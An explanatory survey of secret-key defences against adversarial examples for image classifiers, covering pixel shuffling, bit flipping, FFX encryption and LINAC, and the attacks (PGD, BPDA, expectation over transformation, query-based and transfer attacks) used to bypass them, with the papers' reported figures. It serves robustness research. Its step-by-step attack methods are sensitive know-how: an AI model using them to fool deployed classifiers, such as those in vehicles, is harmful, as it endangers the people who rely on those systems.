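# Secret keys in defences against adversarial examples, and the attacks that recover or bypass them

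## Adversarial attacks and what a defender may keep secret

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, mislabel it. Most of the research concerns images. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) describe a neural network that labels a photograph of a cat "tabby" with 48% confidence. After they add a little noise, the network labels it a mosquito net with 99.99% confidence, although a person would still see the same cat.

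Some defences transform every image before the classifier receives it, for instance by shuffling its pixels, and use a secret number, called the private key, to fix the details of the transformation. An attacker who knows the algorithm, and even has a copy of the classifier, may still be unable to work out what the classifier will receive. These keyed defences leave the classifier's weak spots in place and try to make harmful changes require a lot of computation to find. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this aim from making a classifier insensitive to small changes.

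### Budgets and measures

An attacker who can change an image freely can defeat any classifier, so a test must limit the size of the change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) count an altered image x′ as adversarial when its distance from the original x is at most ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. If distance is measured with the L-infinity norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight levels. The L2 norm limits the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, which allows a large change in a few places or a small one everywhere. Rusu and colleagues test at 8/255 in L-infinity and at 0.5 in L2.

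Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers have no reason to respect such limits. They defend the limits because they are precise, and because a classifier that fails under a tight limit will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the attacks that the testers tried, so it is only an upper bound on true robustness, and a better attack could lower it. This bound can be loose, as Rusu and colleagues' test of a defence based on JPEG compression shows. The defended classifier had a clean accuracy of 88.15% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. At a budget of 8/255, three attacks used separately reduced its accuracy to 17.49%, 11.90% and 5.36%. But the attacks fooled it on different images,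 and it classified only 0.61% of images correctly under all three.

Some papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attacked images whose classification changes from correct to wrong. This rate depends on which images are in the denominator. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack turns 60 of those into errors. Robust accuracy is 30%, while the attack success rate is 60% of all the images or 67% of those the classifier originally got right. AprilPyone and Kiya's formula divides by the number of test images, but for their main results they apply it to 1,000 images that the defended classifier already classified correctly, so those rates are shares of correctly classified images. Their accuracy under attack also counts any image the classifier got wrong before the attack and right afterwards, whereas Rusu and colleagues count only images it got right both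 times.

### How an attack uses the gradient

A classifier turns an image into a score for each class, and the loss measures how badly those scores fit the correct label. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the weights, which are the numbers inside the network. An attacker instead changes the image to increase the loss. To do so, he uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each pixel value increases. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

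The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value once, by the full budget, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Run the classifier on the current image, compute the loss, and work backwards to the gradient.
3. Move each pixel value by a small amount α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
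4. Bring any value that has gone outside the budget back to the edge, and return to step 2.

In symbols, with f for the classifier, L for the loss, y for the correct label and Π for the return to the budget in step 4:

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_i), y))\big)$$

AprilPyone and Kiya use 50 steps of 2/255. At a budget of 8/255, a pixel value can cross the whole permitted range in eight steps, so the attack has plenty of steps to reverse a bad early move.

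Decent evidence suggests that PGD is close to the best attack that uses gradients alone. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will find much worse errors, though they do not rule out rare ones that gradients fail to reach. PGD hardly ever fails against an undefended network. At 8/255, it had a 100% success rate against AprilPyone and Kiya's ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which had a clean accuracy of 95.45%. The best-known remedy is adversarial training, in which the defender trains the network on adversarial examples generated by PGD. Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 this way, and Athalye, Carlini and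 Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, independently measured 47% for the same defence. Both figures are far below the clean accuracy of an ordinary network, which explains much of the appeal of a defence said to avoid this loss of accuracy.

Everything in PGD depends on step 2. The current image is one that the attacker has just made up, so no dataset contains it and no table of past answers covers it. He has to be able to run the defended classifier on this image, and on the next one, and to differentiate through it each time. Now suppose the defender inserts a keyed transformation T, with key k, in front of the classifier. The gradient becomes a product of two parts:

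$$\nabla_x L(f(T_k(x)), y) = J_k(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\quad \text{at } z = T_k(x)$$

Here z is the transformed image and J is the matrix of derivatives of each value in z with respect to each value in x. An attacker with the weights can compute the right-hand factor for any z. Without the key, the attacker doesn't know which z the image x will become, or the J needed to carry the gradient back to the pixels. T itself may be smooth. A pixel shuffle, for example, is very easy to differentiate if the shuffle is known.

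Gradient-free attacks avoid the backward pass, but they require the true classifier's response to images the attacker chooses, or a surrogate model that responds in much the same way. Some estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the classifier's confidence changes. Others use only the predicted label and search along the boundary between two classes, which takes many more queries.

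### When only the gradient is missing

Long before keyed defences became common, defenders tried to block the backward pass by putting a preprocessing step g with no usable gradient in front of the classifier. JPEG compression is one such step. It rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the output unchanged and occasionally makes it jump, which causes plain PGD to stall.

Athalye and colleagues answered with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real g forwards to get the defended classifier's true output, but replaces g with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. The most common stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Preprocessing of this sort is meant to leave the picture roughly as it was, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can take the gradient of f at g(x) and apply it directly to x. Each step is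 slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it still succeeds. The true forward pass is essential. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another.

Nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker. Seven of them relied on unusable gradients, and Athalye and colleagues used BPDA and two companion techniques to break six of the seven completely and the other one partly. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence of its own, reports similar results in later tests. JPEG compression and a "barrage" of random image transformations both fell below 10% robust accuracy on two of its test networks against attacks that took the defence into account, even at the smaller budget of 4/255.

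A keyed transformation is harder to attack with BPDA. Rusu and colleagues point out that BPDA requires the attacker to compute the exact forward transformation, which he cannot do without the key. AprilPyone and Kiya add that their transformed images do not resemble the originals, so the identity function is a poor stand-in for the transformation. The missing key seems the more serious obstacle, since an attacker who could run the transformation could train a better stand-in on pairs of original and transformed images.

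### Which secrets are permissible

In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Methods leak, and a leaked method is hard to replace. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to adversarial examples and say that it is unreasonable to assume the algorithm is secret, even when the attacker has no access to the model's internals. They do allow the defender a small secret, provided that it is easily replaceable and non-extractable. The defender must have an efficient way to generate a new secret after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system must learn nothing about the secret.

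Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to the network's output, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the output he expected from the output he observed. They accept random numbers that the defender draws anew for each input, as long as the attacker knows the distribution they come from. Such randomness is often a weak defence, because an image that fools the classifier under a moderate number of draws will often fool it under the next draw as well. Expectation over transformation (EOT) finds such images by averaging gradients over many draws.

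A keyed defence uses a fixed secret instead. The key is normally the seed of a pseudo-random generator, a number that determines everything the generator produces. In Rusu and colleagues' defence it is a 64-bit integer. The defender uses the same seed when training the classifier and when running it. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019) explains why this can help. A classifier given a new random transformation each time can only learn to do well on average, and it loses accuracy, whereas one always given the same transformation can adapt to it. The drawback is that the secret does not change while the attacker studies it.

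Drawing a new seed is easy, but the classifier works properly only with the seed it was trained on, so the defender has to retrain the model to replace the key, as AprilPyone and Kiya acknowledge. Retraining a small CIFAR-10 network takes little work, but a large model already installed in many products would hardly meet the condition that the key be "easily" replaced.

The other condition is harder to judge. AprilPyone and Kiya state that nobody can extract the key from the training data or from the model. The claim about the training data is plausible, since the key is independent of the original images. The claim about the model is an empirical one, because training fits the weights to images transformed with the key, so the weights must contain some information about it. Attacks on keyed defences test whether an attacker can use that information.

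*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018), an earlier paper from the same Geneva group, sets stricter requirements for the key and is more open about the defence's weaknesses. The key should contain at least as much randomness as the images themselves, and each installation should have its own, so every self-driving car, for example, would carry an individually trained classifier. The paper also concedes that an attacker who saw the output of the secret transformation could easily discover the key, or could train a differentiable copy of the transformation and not need the key. It therefore assumes that the classifier runs on a protected server or a special chip. This means the system's intermediate values must also stay secret, and the key is only as safe as the hardware that conceals them.

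Finally, the defender can withhold the weights, alone or along with a key. Weights make a poor secret because they are hard to replace and anyone who receives a copy of the model has them. Hiding them also gives limited protection, because adversarial examples computed on one network often work on another, even one with a different design and training data. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate network and then applies it to the target.

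### Who knows what

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Keyed defences differ in their threat models more than their shared vocabulary suggests. The last column of the table shows whether the attacker can submit an image of his choice and see the classifier's answer with the correct key in place.

| Threat model | Algorithm | Training data | Weights | Key | Answers under the correct key |
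|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, "white-box" | Yes | Not specified | Yes | No fixed key; fresh randomness hidden | Yes |
| Taran and colleagues, 2018, "gray-box" | Yes | Yes | Not granted | No | Yes |
| Taran and colleagues, 2019, "gray-box" | Yes | Yes | Not granted | No | Not specified |
| AprilPyone and Kiya, "black-box" | Yes | Not specified | No | No | No; only answers under a key of his own |
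| AprilPyone and Kiya, "white-box" | Yes | Yes, enough to train a substitute | Yes | No | No |
| Rusu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

"White-box" normally means that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model. AprilPyone and Kiya use it to mean knowledge of everything except the key. Rusu and colleagues adopt the same threat model, in which the attacker has the architecture, the training data, the weights and every detail of the transformation except the seed. Without the seed, the attacker cannot run the defended classifier, which PGD, BPDA and the gradient-free attacks require.

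With a keyed defence, robustness to a white-box attacker does not imply robustness to a black-box one. The implication is otherwise a useful rule of thumb because, as Carlini and colleagues note, a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. Here, the "white-box" attacker in the last two rows holds the weights but sees no answers, while the attacker in Taran and colleagues' 2018 paper sees the answers without being given the weights. Neither is stronger than the other, so a defence that stops the first could still fall to the second.

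It is also unclear how often a defender could keep the answers hidden in practice. AprilPyone and Kiya suggest two uses for their method. In one, each user of an online service must supply the key, and a stranger with the wrong key gets useless answers. In the other, the provider stores the key inside a product, such as a self-driving car. But anyone can hold a picture up in front of a car and watch what it does, and the car will have applied the correct key. An attack that used this would fall outside the stated threat model, so by Carlini and colleagues' rules it would not count as a break of the defence, though it could still matter to the car's owner.

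## Shuffling and encrypting pixels with a secret key

A keyed transformation has to scramble an image enough to hinder an attacker but leave enough structure for a neural network to learn from. Shuffling all the pixels is the simplest method, but it leaves too little structure in photographs.

### Permuting the whole image

In 2018, Taran and colleagues used a secret key to fix one random order for all the pixels in an image, then trained and ran an ordinary network on images rearranged in that order. The shuffle loses no information, since anyone with the key could put the pixels back.

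They tested the idea on two sets of greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Each set has ten classes, and each image is 28 pixels square. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each set with the fast gradient sign method and with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. They ran three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, measuring the change in L2, L-infinity and L0 (the number of pixels changed).

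On MNIST, all three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack raised an ordinary network's error from 1% to practically 100%, but the keyed network's only from 3% to between 8.64% and 14.53%. On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary network's error rose from 7.5% to practically 100%, and the keyed network's from 11.5% to at most 13.48%. The cruder fast gradient sign method did more damage to the keyed networks, with errors of 18% on MNIST and 27.5% on Fashion-MNIST. This is probably because Taran and colleagues appear to have computed the attacks on the ordinary network and then given the altered images to the keyed one. The Carlini-Wagner attack makes the smallest change that fools the network it was computed on, and a change that only just works there seldom fools another network, whereas the fast gradient sign method always makes a change of full size. If the attacks were computed this way, the figures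 show how well the defence stops an attacker who ignores it, and one who adapted to it might do better.

Guessing the key looks hopeless because there are 784! ways to order 784 pixels, or about 2^6413. Taran and colleagues required the key to contain as much randomness as the image. A truly random order would meet this requirement, since an image of 784 pixels at 8 bits each holds at most 6,272 bits. They also argued that an attacker who cannot see the shuffled image cannot train a substitute for the shuffle, but Rusu and colleagues later did so against a block-wise version.

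The defence has a more immediate problem with photographs. Image classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, which slide small filters, often three pixels wide, across the picture and respond to edges and textures wherever they occur. This works because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike. After a full shuffle, neighbouring pixels come from unrelated parts of the scene, so the filters can no longer detect the original edges and textures. Shuffling does less harm to the classification of digits, probably because they sit in the middle of the frame and the brightness of a single pixel is already a useful clue.

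When Taran and colleagues tried the full shuffle on CIFAR-10 in 2019, the error on unattacked images rose from 21% to 47.03%. AprilPyone and Kiya repeated the test with a stronger network and got a clean accuracy of 65.16%, against 95.45% without the shuffle. On ImageNet, a standard set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, their accuracy fell from 73.70% to 9.99%.

### Several keyed channels

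In its 2019 paper, the Geneva group tried to recover the lost accuracy by using several keys at once. Each channel of the system has its own key, shuffle and trained network, and the defender adds up the class scores from all the channels. Taran and colleagues argue that this also makes the attacker's job harder, since most of the channels have to be fooled together. On MNIST, going from one channel to 25 cut the clean error from 2.83% to 1.4%, and the error under the three Carlini-Wagner attacks from 8.85–13.87% to 3.51–4.4%. On CIFAR-10, where shuffling had raised the clean error by 26 percentage points, the same change reduced it only from 47.03% to 39%.

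Changing what the key controls worked much better. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, with a coefficient for the strength of each. The defender computes these coefficients, reverses the signs of some of them according to the key, and converts the result back into an image:

$$T_k(x) = W^{-1} P_k W x$$

Here W is the cosine transform and P is a diagonal matrix whose entries are 1 or −1. Reversing signs across the whole range of coefficients was no better than shuffling pixels. Taran and colleagues then divided the coefficients into four groups, left the coarsest group alone, and had each channel reverse signs in only one of the other three. The picture remains recognisable, with a streaky distortion. The clean error on CIFAR-10 was 21.2% with three networks, about the same as the ordinary network's, and 19.2%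 with fifteen. The attacks raised the error with fifteen networks to at most 23.28%.

This is a large improvement on 39%, but the comparison makes the defence look better than it should. The ordinary network it matched had an error of 21%, whereas AprilPyone and Kiya's had less than 5%. Fifteen networks voting together would also usually beat one network even without keys, so fifteen ordinary networks would have been a fairer baseline.

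Reversing signs also gave less protection than shuffling against the L0 attack, which changes a few pixels by a lot. On MNIST, the attack produced a 17.42% error against 15 sign-reversing channels, compared with 4.4% against 25 shuffled ones. Taran and colleagues observe that preserving the local structure of an image helps the classifier but leaves the data more vulnerable to attack. They think this matters less for natural images, where the L0 attack did little harm, and add that a detector could easily spot such strong noise. Setting the chosen coefficients to zero instead of reversing their signs gave a similar clean error and slightly higher errors under attack. The follow-up, *Robustification of deep net classifiers by key based diversified aggregation with pre-filtering* (2019), adds a filtering step and also aims to defend against attacks that do not use gradients.

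### Transforming small blocks

Shuffling pixels only within small blocks, and leaving the blocks where they are, preserves local structure with less computation. AprilPyone and Kiya proposed this in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (May 2020), and their October paper on block-wise transformation added two more methods. All three come from perceptual image encryption, which turns a picture into another that hides what the original shows but that a computer can still compress or learn from. In *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that provably secure full encryption, such as AES, is safer. Perceptual encryption gives up some of that security so that ordinary learning algorithms can use the output directly.

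The three methods share the same outline:

1. Divide the image into square blocks of M by M pixels.
2. Write out each block as a list b of n = 3M² numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel.
3. Use the key to generate one random vector of length n, and use it to transform the list for every block in the same way.
4. Turn each list back into a block, and put the block back in its original place.

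**Pixel shuffling** uses a random ordering v of the numbers from 1 to n:

$$b'(k) = b(v_k)$$

The list includes all three colours, so a red value can end up as a green or blue one. The October paper's formula and pseudocode define shuffles that undo each other, but this doesn't affect security because the inverse of a random ordering is just as random.

**Bit flipping** uses a random vector r of zeros and ones, half of each. It leaves a value alone where r is 0 and reverses all eight of its bits where r is 1, which amounts to subtracting it from 255:

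$$b'(k) = \begin{cases} b(k) & r_k = 0 \\ 255 - b(k) & r_k = 1 \end{cases}$$

The result is a photographic negative at half the positions in each block.

**FFX encryption** chooses positions in the same way but replaces the subtraction with a real cipher:

$$b'(k) = \begin{cases} b(k) & r_k = 0 \\ \mathrm{Enc}(b(k), P) & r_k = 1 \end{cases}$$

FFX is a format-preserving cipher, so its output has the same format as its input. Here it turns one three-digit number into another under a password P, so a pixel value between 0 and 255 becomes a number between 0 and 999. There are only 256 possible inputs, so the defender can encrypt them all once and store the results in a table. The defender then divides the encrypted values by the largest value to bring them back into the range from 0 to 1.

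This example uses a block of 2 by 2 pixels, whose twelve values are listed pixel by pixel as red, green and blue. The key produces v = (7, 3, 12, 1, 10, 5, 8, 2, 11, 4, 9, 6) for shuffling and r = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) for the other two methods. The encrypted numbers in the last row are invented, since the real ones depend on the password.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
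|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 120, 40 | 210, 130, 50 | 90, 60, 30 | 100, 70, 20 |
| Pixel shuffling | 90, 40, 20 | 200, 100, 130 | 60, 120, 70 | 210, 30, 50 |
| Bit flipping | 55, 120, 40 | 45, 125, 50 | 165, 60, 225 | 100, 70, 235 |
| FFX, before division | 417, 120, 40 | 32, 905, 50 | 688, 60, 251 | 100, 70, 760 |

The first shuffled value is 90 because v begins with 7 and the seventh value in the original list is 90. The first flipped value is 255 − 200 = 55.

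Suppose an attacker raises the first value from 200 to 201. After shuffling, the top right pixel's red value is one level higher. After bit flipping, the change stays in the top left pixel, but the value falls from 55 to 54. With FFX, 201 has its own entry in the table, which might be 86 or 930, so a change of one level can become a change of hundreds.

Shuffling and flipping therefore do not remove adversarial noise or change the size of a perturbation in any norm. They protect the classifier only because the attacker does not know where each change will end up or what sign it will have. FFX does disrupt the noise at half the positions, but the other half of the values reach the classifier unaltered, and an attacker who knew which ones they were could put every change there.

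### Counting the keys

In pixel shuffling, the first place in the new list can take any of n values, the next any of the remaining n − 1, and so on, which gives n! orderings. For bit flipping and FFX, the key only decides which half of the positions to alter, so the number of possibilities is

$$\binom{n}{n/2} = \frac{n!}{(n/2)!\,(n/2)!}$$

A 2 by 2 colour block has n = 12, which gives 12! = 479,001,600 shuffles but only 924 flipping patterns (the ways to choose six positions out of twelve). A 4 by 4 block has n = 48, which gives 48! shuffles (about 2^203) and about 3.2 × 10^13 flipping patterns (about 2^45).

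These counts can overstate how much an attacker has to guess. A generator with a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2^64 different shuffles, even if more are possible. The attacker also may not need the exact key. Two shuffles that differ by a single swap produce nearly the same image, so the attacker can search for one that is close enough and improve it step by step.

For FFX, however, the count may be too low because it leaves out the password. AprilPyone and Kiya say that the password does not matter, since the cipher's output always has three digits, and that an attacker can assume any password. This is hard to accept without a test, because a different password gives a different table and the network has learned from only one.

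### Results by block size

AprilPyone and Kiya trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for each method and block size, and fine-tuned a 50-layer one on ImageNet for each method at block size 4. The table below gives each network's clean accuracy and the attack success rates, in percent. An attack's success rate is the share of correctly classified images on which it succeeded. PGD and the two attacks listed after it had a budget of 8/255. SPSA estimates the gradient from small random changes, and NATTACK learns a distribution of perturbations likely to cause errors. OnePixel could change up to ten pixels in these tests.

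| Method and block size | Clean accuracy | PGD | SPSA | NATTACK | OnePixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| No defence | 95.45 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 79.90 |
| Pixel shuffling, 2 | 94.45 | 9.80 | 11.30 | 0.80 | 9.50 |
| Pixel shuffling, 4 | 91.84 | 3.30 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 5.00 |
| Pixel shuffling, 8 | 85.12 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0.00 | 3.90 |
| Pixel shuffling, 16 | 76.22 | 3.42 | 3.37 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
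| Bit flipping, 2 | 95.32 | 9.62 | 10.25 | 0.70 | 10.50 |
| Bit flipping, 4 | 93.41 | 4.64 | 4.29 | 0.20 | 5.30 |
| Bit flipping, 8 | 91.54 | 84.34 | 88.14 | 32.50 | 21.40 |
| Bit flipping, 16 | 92.68 | 98.98 | 98.24 | 71.80 | 27.10 |
| FFX, 2 | 93.67 | 1.77 | 2.46 | 1.90 | 6.30 |
| FFX, 4 | 92.30 | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.10 | 3.90 |
| FFX, 8 | 91.99 | 1.41 | 3.57 | 4.20 | 2.00 |
| FFX, 16 | 91.38 | 1.60 | 6.62 | 6.30 | 3.20 |
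| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| No defence | 73.70 | 100.00 | 99.60 | 97.80 | 13.30 |
| Pixel shuffling, 4 | 72.41 | 5.69 | 6.26 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| Bit flipping, 4 | 72.63 | 6.56 | 6.16 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| FFX, 4 | 72.18 | 3.77 | 5.77 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

They also ran the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack and a related L1 attack. Both succeeded less than 1% of the time, except against bit flipping at the two larger block sizes, where the highest success rate was 8.75%.

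Pixel shuffling loses accuracy steadily as the blocks grow. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels square, so a block size of 16 leaves only four blocks, and the 65.16% accuracy for shuffling the full image is consistent with this trend. Bit flipping and FFX don't move pixel values, and their accuracy stays above 91% at every block size. AprilPyone and Kiya recommend a block size of 4 for all three methods.

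The main result came from FFX at that size, which had an accuracy of 92.30% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 91.48% under PGD. On ImageNet, the two figures were 72.18% and 71.43%. A fast form of adversarial training reached 83.80% and 46.44% on CIFAR-10. By these figures, FFX nearly doubled the robust accuracy and also classified ordinary images better.

FFX's lead over the other two keyed methods is less certain. When Kiya and colleagues ran PGD again on the same models at block size 4, it succeeded on 3.82% of images for shuffling, 3.18% for bit flipping and 4.37% for FFX. FFX had previously done best but now did worst, so gaps of two or three percentage points are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

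The failure of bit flipping at block sizes 8 and 16 is too large to explain that way. A shortage of keys doesn't explain it either, since a 16 by 16 block has about 2^763 flipping patterns, compared with 2^45 for the 4 by 4 block, which resisted attack. The network's filters may be able to adapt to a small pattern because it repeats every few pixels. A pattern that repeats only every 16 pixels is effectively random for a filter three pixels wide, so the network may instead learn to recognise shapes whether or not their values are reversed. Such a network would respond in much the same way under any key, so an attack computed with the wrong key would work. Measuring the accuracy of the large-block models under wrong keys would test this explanation.

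### Attacks with the wrong key

AprilPyone and Kiya ran all the attacks on the keyed models in that table, white-box and black-box alike, with a key of the attacker's own, never the defender's. If k is the defender's key and k′ the attacker's, he searches for a perturbation δ that maximises

$$L\big(f(T_{k'}(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

and the test then checks whether the same δ fools f(T_k(x + δ)).

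The attacker has trouble because the model barely works under k′. Kiya and colleagues tried 100 random wrong keys on CIFAR-10 models with a block size of 4. Average accuracy was 20.15% for pixel shuffling, 12.50% for bit flipping and 18.45% for FFX, compared with 10% for random guessing. PGD is therefore run on a model that already gets most of the images wrong, and the gradient it follows has little to do with the model's behaviour under the correct key. The resulting perturbation is probably not much better than random noise, which a classifier usually tolerates at 8/255.

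The low success rates are therefore good evidence that a randomly guessed key gives the attacker almost no help at block size 4. They are poor evidence of robustness as the term is used for adversarial training, where PGD attacks the network using its true gradients. The 91.48% figure comes from an attacker who lacks the key, so it isn't directly comparable with the 46.44% figure, which comes from an attacker with full knowledge of the network.

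AprilPyone and Kiya did test stronger attacks. In their May 2020 paper, the attacker shuffles the image with a guessed key, runs PGD on the shuffled version and then reverses the shuffle. The model still classified 89.66% of images correctly at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, but only 61.60% at 32/255. In the October paper, the attacker averages gradients over 30 keys, as in expectation over transformation. This succeeded on less than 2% of images for shuffling and bit flipping, and on 5.24% for FFX. Averaging suits defences that draw new randomness each time, but here the key is fixed, and the average of 30 gradients from wrong keys need not be close to the gradient for the right one. The paper's key searches were a more serious threat, at least to bit flipping.

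Later work on larger models used similar tests. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) started from a vision transformer, a network that reads an image as a series of patches. Other researchers had already trained it on about 14 million images, and they fine-tuned it on ImageNet pictures shuffled in 4 by 4 blocks. Clean accuracy was 83.40%, about 1.7 points below the same model without a key. Starting from a trained model also reduces the training needed to replace a key or give every device its own, which addresses a practical objection to keyed defences.

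To attack these models, they computed adversarial examples either on the original model, without a key, or on a copy that they had fine-tuned with a guessed key. Neither attack was effective. Surprisingly, the attack with the guessed key was the weaker one against the fully fine-tuned models. Kiya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results hint at why. Their shuffling model correctly classified 27.77% of plain images, but only 20.15% of images shuffled with the wrong key. A model with the wrong key can resemble the defended model less than a model with no key does, so an attack that includes a defence's algorithm is not necessarily a strong test of that defence.

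The low success rates of SPSA and NATTACK in the black-box columns come from querying the classifier with the wrong key, so they don't show that a keyed classifier resists these attacks. In November 2020, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, reran both attacks on a model that transformed each query with the correct key. The attacker still did not know the key and could see only the model's outputs. Against pixel shuffling at block size 4, the success rate of SPSA rose from 3.00% in the earlier table to 99.71%, and that of NATTACK rose from 0.20% to 99.90%, although NATTACK ran for only 100 iterations instead of 500. Both attacks also succeeded more than 99% of the time against the full shuffle. AprilPyone and Kiya responded by combining several models with different keys.

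## Encoding an image with a small network started from a secret seed

Anyone who learns the pattern of a pixel shuffle or a bit flip can undo it exactly. Rusu and colleagues wanted a keyed transformation that was "difficult to invert and approximate". Their defence, Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding (LINAC), trains a new small neural network on each image and gives the classifier some of that network's internal values in place of the image's colours. The key fixes the network's starting weights and the order in which it learns the pixels.

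### A picture stored as a function

A digital image is normally a grid of colour values. An implicit neural representation stores the same image as a function. A small network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns the pixel's red, green and blue values, and running it once at every position redraws the picture. Each network represents a single image. Training it to do so is called fitting, and it means reducing the reconstruction loss:

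$$\mathcal{L}(\phi, x) = \sum_{p} \lVert \Phi_\phi(p) - x(p) \rVert_2^2$$

Here p is a pixel position, x(p) is the true colour there, and Φ is the network with weights φ. The loss sums the squared colour errors over all pixels. It does not use the image's class label, so the defender can fit a network to an image he has never seen.

The network in LINAC doesn't receive the raw coordinates. Neighbouring pixels have nearly equal coordinates, which makes it hard for a network to give them very different colours. Rusu and colleagues therefore scale each coordinate d to lie between −1 and 1 and replace it with a set of waves:

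$$\gamma(d) = [\sin(2^0\pi d), \cos(2^0\pi d), \ldots, \sin(2^{F-1}\pi d), \cos(2^{F-1}\pi d)]$$

With F = 5 frequencies, each coordinate becomes ten numbers, so a pixel position becomes twenty. For example, a coordinate of 0.5 becomes 1, 0, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, the fastest wave completes a cycle about every two pixels, so the network can represent fine detail if it trains for long enough.

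Many classifiers of implicit representations take the fitted weights as input, as Kim, Lee and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Robustness of Implicit Neural Representation-Based Classifiers*. LINAC instead uses activations, the outputs of the hidden units when the network runs at a particular pixel. Every pixel gets its own list of activations, so the result is a grid with the same layout as the original picture, and an ordinary convolutional classifier can process it.

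### The algorithm

The small network has five hidden layers of 256 units each. The units are of the common ReLU type, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. For a CIFAR-10 image, Rusu and colleagues compute the encoding as follows:

1. Seed a random number generator with the private key, a 64-bit integer, and draw the network's starting weights from it.
2. Use the same generator to put the 1,024 pixels in a random order, and divide them into 32 batches of 32.
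3. For each batch, compute the reconstruction loss on those pixels and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network has gone through the whole image 10 times. These 10 passes, or epochs, make 320 adjustments.
5. Run the fitted network at every pixel position and record the 256 activations of the middle hidden layer.
6. Stack the lists into an "activation image" of 32 by 32 positions with 256 channels, and give this to the classifier.

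The adjustments use Adam, a standard refinement of gradient descent, with a learning rate that starts at 0.001 and falls almost to zero. The generator restarts from the key for every image, so all images share the same starting weights and sequence of pixel orders.

The defender can choose which layer to record, K. Rusu and colleagues use K = 2 and call this the middle layer, which is right if the five hidden layers are numbered from 0 to 4. Read literally, their formula for the encoding stops one layer earlier. But then K = 0 would give the classifier only coordinates, which are the same for every image, and its accuracy should be about 10%, the level expected from guessing. They report 50.32% for K = 0.

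The classifier is a WideResNet-70-16, a large convolutional network. Only its first layer has to change, to accept 256 channels instead of three, which adds less than 0.2% to the number of weights. Rusu and colleagues trained it for 1,000 epochs without adversarial examples, using CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. Because the pasting happens before the encoding and keeps producing new images, it is hard to encode the training set once and store the result. The whole training run requires fitting about 50 million small networks, each from the same starting weights and discarded after use.

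### Why every image needs the same starting weights

Two networks can produce exactly the same image from different internal activations. Swapping units 5 and 9 in the middle layer of a fitted network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output colours unchanged but swaps channels 5 and 9 of the activation image. The units in that layer alone can be ordered in 256! ways. If the network for each image started from different random weights, channel 5 might mark the sky in one image and a dark edge in the next. A convolutional filter applies a fixed weight to each channel, so it would have no consistent pattern to learn.

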